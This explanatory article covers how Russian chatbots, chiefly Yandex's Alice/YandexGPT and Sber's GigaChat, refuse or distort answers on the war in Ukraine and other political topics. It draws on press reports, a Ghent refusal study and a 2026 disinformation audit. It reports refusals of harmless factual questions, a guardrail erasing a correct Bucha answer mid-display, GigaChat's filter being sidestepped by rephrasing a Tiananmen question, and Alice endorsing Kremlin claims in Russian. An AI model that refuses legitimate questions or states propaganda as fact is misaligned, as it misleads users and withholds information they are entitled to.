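*Putin Wants Russia to Win the Artificial Intelligence Race* (Dubow, 2023), an opinion article of 14 November, reported that Alice and Sber's GigaChat both refused to say what had caused the "Special Military Operation", the Russian government's name for its invasion of Ukraine. Both also refused to say what Russia was doing to promote AI research. The second refusal is odd, because the government had published a national AI strategy in 2019 and was proud of it. ChatGPT answered such questions in Russian.

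Dubow did not say when he asked, which version he used or whether he had opened the "Let's make it up" skill. Outside the skill, his questions would have gone to Alice's older systems, which may have had no answer about AI research. He also did not quote the replies, so readers can't tell whether they were refusals or failures to understand. But GigaChat was a language model, and its refusals make it more plausible that YandexGPT 2 also refused.

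Other examples from these months are scarce. Мальцев, who compared chatbots for journalists between September and December 2023, marked YandexGPT down for refusing some requests. This is better evidence that the language model itself refused requests, but it doesn't show what happened to Dubow's questions. Straight Arrow News' *'Alice,' Russia's AI, says 'better keep quiet' on Putin, political questions* reports that when Thomas Kent, a professor at Columbia University, asked Alice whether Russia was a democracy, it replied, "I don't understand this topic." The test probably came later, since the article puts Alice's monthly users at 66 million, compared with 61.5 million in September 2023.

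Dubow offered a reason why the model might refuse even questions that nobody in the government would mind. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a company that fears one bad answer has to block everything that might produce it.

### The disputes of May 2024

By May 2024, Alice ran on YandexGPT 3, and Russian officials had begun to complain that it said too little. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called the chatbot a "terrible coward". The Bell's *Medvedev threatens reprisals against Yandex bosses over GPT chatbot* reports that it would not say when the United States had passed a law allowing the seizure of Russian assets, or where a monument to the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera stood. Its reply was "I'm still just learning and I don't want to look stupid."

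The question about the American law was a poor test of whether the model avoids political topics. Congress passed the law in April 2024, after YandexGPT 3 Pro had already reached business customers, so the model could hardly have learned the date in training. Medvedev's last example is harder to explain. He asked for the straight-line distance from Kyiv to Belgorod, a Russian city that Ukrainian forces often shelled, and got the correct answer of 429 km. When he repeated the question, the chatbot avoided answering.

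Medvedev wrote that such failures gave grounds to regard Yandex's managers as "foreign agents". The threat was serious because the label is a legal status that bars people from standing for election or publishing advertising, among other restrictions, and because Yandex's Russian business was then passing to new Russian owners. The Bell pointed out that the managers he threatened had chosen to stay in Russia after the invasion.

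Later that month, Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, raised the matter at a forum in St Petersburg. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia's Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* gives his two questions as "Who does Donbas belong to?" and "What happened in Bucha?" Donbas is the part of eastern Ukraine that Russia claims to have annexed, and Bucha is a town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in early 2022. Neither Alice nor Marusia, the assistant of the social network VKontakte, would answer. Fadeyev had expected "hard propaganda" from ChatGPT but found that it gave both sides' opinions. He asked why Russian tools were more hesitant.

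Alexander Kraynov, Yandex's director of AI development, answered him at the event. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) quotes him as saying, "Avoiding the answer is the best thing we can do for now." He said that if Yandex had answered badly, the authorities would most likely have banned it. He added that mistakes were tolerable on some topics, but on others the company could face criminal prosecution.

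Igor Ashmanov, another member of the council, objected to the kind of answer Fadeyev had found in ChatGPT. He argued that companies were marketing these assistants as companions for children, and that a child should hear one answer about Bucha rather than two competing accounts. Yandex therefore had no safe way to reply, because giving both sides would have offended Ashmanov, a wrong answer could have brought in the prosecutors, and refusing to answer had already annoyed Medvedev and Fadeyev.

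### The law on "false information"

In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Bucha is among the most dangerous subjects to discuss under this law. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for what he said about the killings there in a YouTube broadcast.

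Yandex would have struggled to guarantee that a language model never repeated similar statements, because they appear widely on the web. A prosecutor might not have been able to show that somebody at Yandex "knowingly" spread a sentence written by a machine, but few managers would have wanted to risk prosecution.

Kraynov had some reason to stress the danger, since it excused a product that officials were criticising to his face. But he was also admitting that Yandex avoided answers on purpose, and the company had little to gain from inventing that. He spoke in May 2024 and did not discuss version 2. However, the law was already in force when Yandex released the first YandexGPT, so the same motive very probably applied in 2023.

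### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A company can make a model refuse questions in several ways. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), a study from Ghent University in Belgium, sorts refusals mainly into canned and generated ones.

A canned refusal is a message that somebody wrote in advance. Usually a separate program, called a guardrail, checks the user's question, the model's answer or both, and shows the message when it detects a forbidden subject. The language model may have written a perfectly good answer, or it may never have received the question. (Some services return an error instead, but the Yandex model in the study never did.)

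In a generated refusal, the model itself writes that it can't or won't answer, usually because it learned to do so in fine-tuning or through RLHF. Its output is partly random, so it may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Version 2 had no RLHF at launch, but it could still have learned refusals from fine-tuning examples or followed standing instructions added to the prompt. A guardrail would have worked with any version.

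A guardrail is useful to a company worried about a ban because engineers can add a subject to it without retraining the model. But guardrails can be crude. *Certain topics are temporarily restricted*, an article by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, gives an example from GigaChat, which refused to describe the events in Tiananmen Square in 1989. When Meduza's journalists asked instead about a photo of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing, GigaChat described the crackdown and the civilian deaths.

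Either method could explain what happened with Medvedev's distance question. A model that composes its own refusals might, by chance, answer the first time and refuse the second. A guardrail that looks only at the latest question should treat two identical questions alike, but one that also considers the earlier conversation might become stricter after several questions about Ukraine. GigaChat seems to have worked that way in 2025. After Meduza asked about Navalny's death more than once, the chatbot replied that it needed a pause because sensitive topics kept coming up, and suggested trying again in an hour.

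### The Ghent study

Noels and colleagues sent 14 models the request "Tell me about", followed by a name, for each of 2,371 political figures, including politicians, diplomats, activists and military officers. They used the six official languages of the United Nations, asking each model only in those it supported, and collected 156,486 answers. A separate language model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia entry and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

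Across all the models in the study, 3.3% of answers were refusals. The rate was far higher for the Yandex model tested, YandexGPT 4 Lite, which is two generations newer than YandexGPT 2.

| YandexGPT 4 Lite | Canned | Generated | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 5.7% | 5.9% | 11.6% |
| Asked in French | 7.9% | 6.7% | 14.6% |
| Asked in Russian | 4.0% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Asked in Spanish | 21.2% | 4.9% | 26.1% |
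| Person born in Russia | 23.4% | 7.2% | 30.5% |
| Person born in Asia outside China | 16.9% | 11.3% | 28.2% |
| Person born in Africa | 14.7% | 11.8% | 26.4% |
| Person born in China | 12.7% | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Person born in Latin America | 2.7% | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Person born in another developed country | 5.7% | 10.4% | 16.1% |
| Person born in the United States | 10.5% | 2.9% | 13.4% |

Only GigaChat refused more often in Russian, at 33.5%. No model from outside Russia refused more than 3.4% of the Russian requests. The researchers suggest that the two Russian companies may have tailored their fine-tuning or moderation to a domestic audience.

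That explanation fits the Spanish results less well, because YandexGPT 4 Lite refused almost as often in Spanish as in Russian, and few of Yandex's users speak Spanish. Most of these refusals were canned, so the cause could be a guardrail that works badly in Spanish and blocks names it should let through.

Noels and colleagues also warn that some refusals may reflect ignorance. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model wrote that it did not know the person, and a light model probably has less information about minor politicians than a large one. They argue that even this could be a form of censorship, because the model might have invented a biography but was more careful about certain people. That argument seems weak, since a good assistant should admit ignorance.

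A lack of information is a weak explanation for the model's refusals about people born in Russia. About three-quarters of these refusals were canned, and the model generated its own refusals less often for Russians than for people from most other regions. Both would be expected if the model had more information about Russians but a guardrail blocked many of its answers.

The high refusal rate in Russian is harder to interpret because most of those refusals were classed as generated rather than canned. Ignorance alone would not explain why the model composed refusals four times as often in Russian as in English for the same list of people. But the researchers classed a refusal as canned only if its exact text appeared repeatedly. If Yandex used a prewritten message that included the person's name, the text would differ for each person, and the method would count all those refusals as generated.

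The published rates do not combine the question's language with the politician's birthplace, so they leave out the case that matters most to Yandex's users, a question in Russian about a Russian politician. The researchers released their data, so someone could still calculate that rate.

Noels and colleagues also looked for important facts that models left out when they did answer. For each of 47 people born in Russia, at least 80% of the models' English answers accused the person of the same kind of crime. YandexGPT 4 Lite left out the accusation for only one person, the lowest number of any model, while GPT-4o left it out for 11. Refusals can lower this count, because a model that refuses to discuss somebody can't leave anything out.

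### The same reply in January 2025

Noels and colleagues quote a refusal from YandexGPT 4 Lite about Hunter Biden, the son of the former American president. In translation, it reads, "There are many sites on the Internet with information on this topic", followed by a link to Yandex Search.

Journalists at Holod Media, an independent Russian outlet, got what looks like the same message in January 2025, according to Meduza. They asked YandexGPT in Russian about the reasons for the war in Ukraine and who started it, and then how Navalny died. Both times it replied that many websites had information on the topic and told them to look at the search results. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, answered both questions, though the journalists had to give it the date of Navalny's death. It wrote that Ukraine and most other countries held Russia responsible for the war, and it also gave Russia's justification.

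Meduza called the exercise "by no means scientific", and its article does not name the version of YandexGPT. But two groups of testers received nearly the same sentence in answer to three unrelated questions, so the reply was almost certainly prewritten.

The message also sends people to a search engine that operates under Russian censorship. Res Publica, a Lithuanian website, cites a 2022 study in which Yandex was more likely than Google or Bing to return false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. A user who follows the link may find the Kremlin's answer there, even though the model gave none.

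### From silence to the Kremlin's version

A year later, Alice was answering some questions about the war in Russian, mostly with false claims. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) describes an audit he published in January through Policy Genome, a project he founded. He asked Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek seven questions, each in English, Ukrainian and Russian. The questions covered subjects of Russian disinformation, such as who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre and whether there were secret bioweapon laboratories in Ukraine. Two independent evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

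In Russian, Alice refused none of the seven questions and endorsed the Kremlin's claims in six. In English, it refused six of the seven. In Ukrainian, it mostly either refused or repeated pro-Kremlin claims, as Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews in *Russia's war in Ukraine*.

When asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice first wrote that Russian forces were responsible. Seconds later, a refusal replaced the answer. Samokhodskyi says in *I tested Russia's AI* that he recorded this on video, and concludes that the system "knows the truth" and "is programmed to hide it".

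The second half of that conclusion fits the recording well. Chatbots usually display an answer as the model generates it, so a guardrail that checks the text near the end acts after the user has started reading. In the recording, the model produced a correct answer and something else removed it. This is the clearest evidence that Yandex used a guardrail on Alice's answers as well as, or instead of, training the model to refuse.

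The false answers in Russian need another explanation. They may come from Russian state media in the training data, from fine-tuning examples or from search results that Alice supplied with the question. The language alone doesn't explain them, since the Western models never endorsed the propaganda outright in any of the three languages. DeepSeek did so in two of its seven Russian answers (29%), compared with six for Alice.

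With only seven questions, a single different answer would move Alice's score by 14 percentage points. Because all seven were about known disinformation, the 86% is also weak evidence of how Alice handles politics in general. Samokhodskyi's methodology page for the audit, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the aim was "not to prove intent or infer causality". He went well beyond that aim when he later called Alice's Russian answers an "information weapon".

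The audit included ChatGPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the tests took place at least about two years after the launch of YandexGPT 2. Yandex replaced Alice's main language model in October 2025, and the tests could have taken place before or after that. In 2024, Fadeyev had complained that Alice would not say what happened in Bucha. In the audit, it gave Russian speakers a single confident answer, much as Ashmanov had wanted. Political pressure may have caused this shift, but Yandex also changed the underlying model several times in between.

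### The 2026 law

In July 2026, the State Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, passed a law on AI. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) explains that the law defines "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must develop and run entirely by itself, and "national" ones, which may use foreign open-source components. The law also brings Russia's "spiritual and moral values" into the rules for AI, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). On 2 December, the Kremlin official Boris Rapoport told political consultants that the state needed to build its preferred ideology into AI quickly. In a podcast Meduza released three days later, Anna Ryzhova, a researcher at Germany's University of Passau, discussed why GigaChat and Yandex's Alice AI still refuse even innocent questions about Vladimir Putin.
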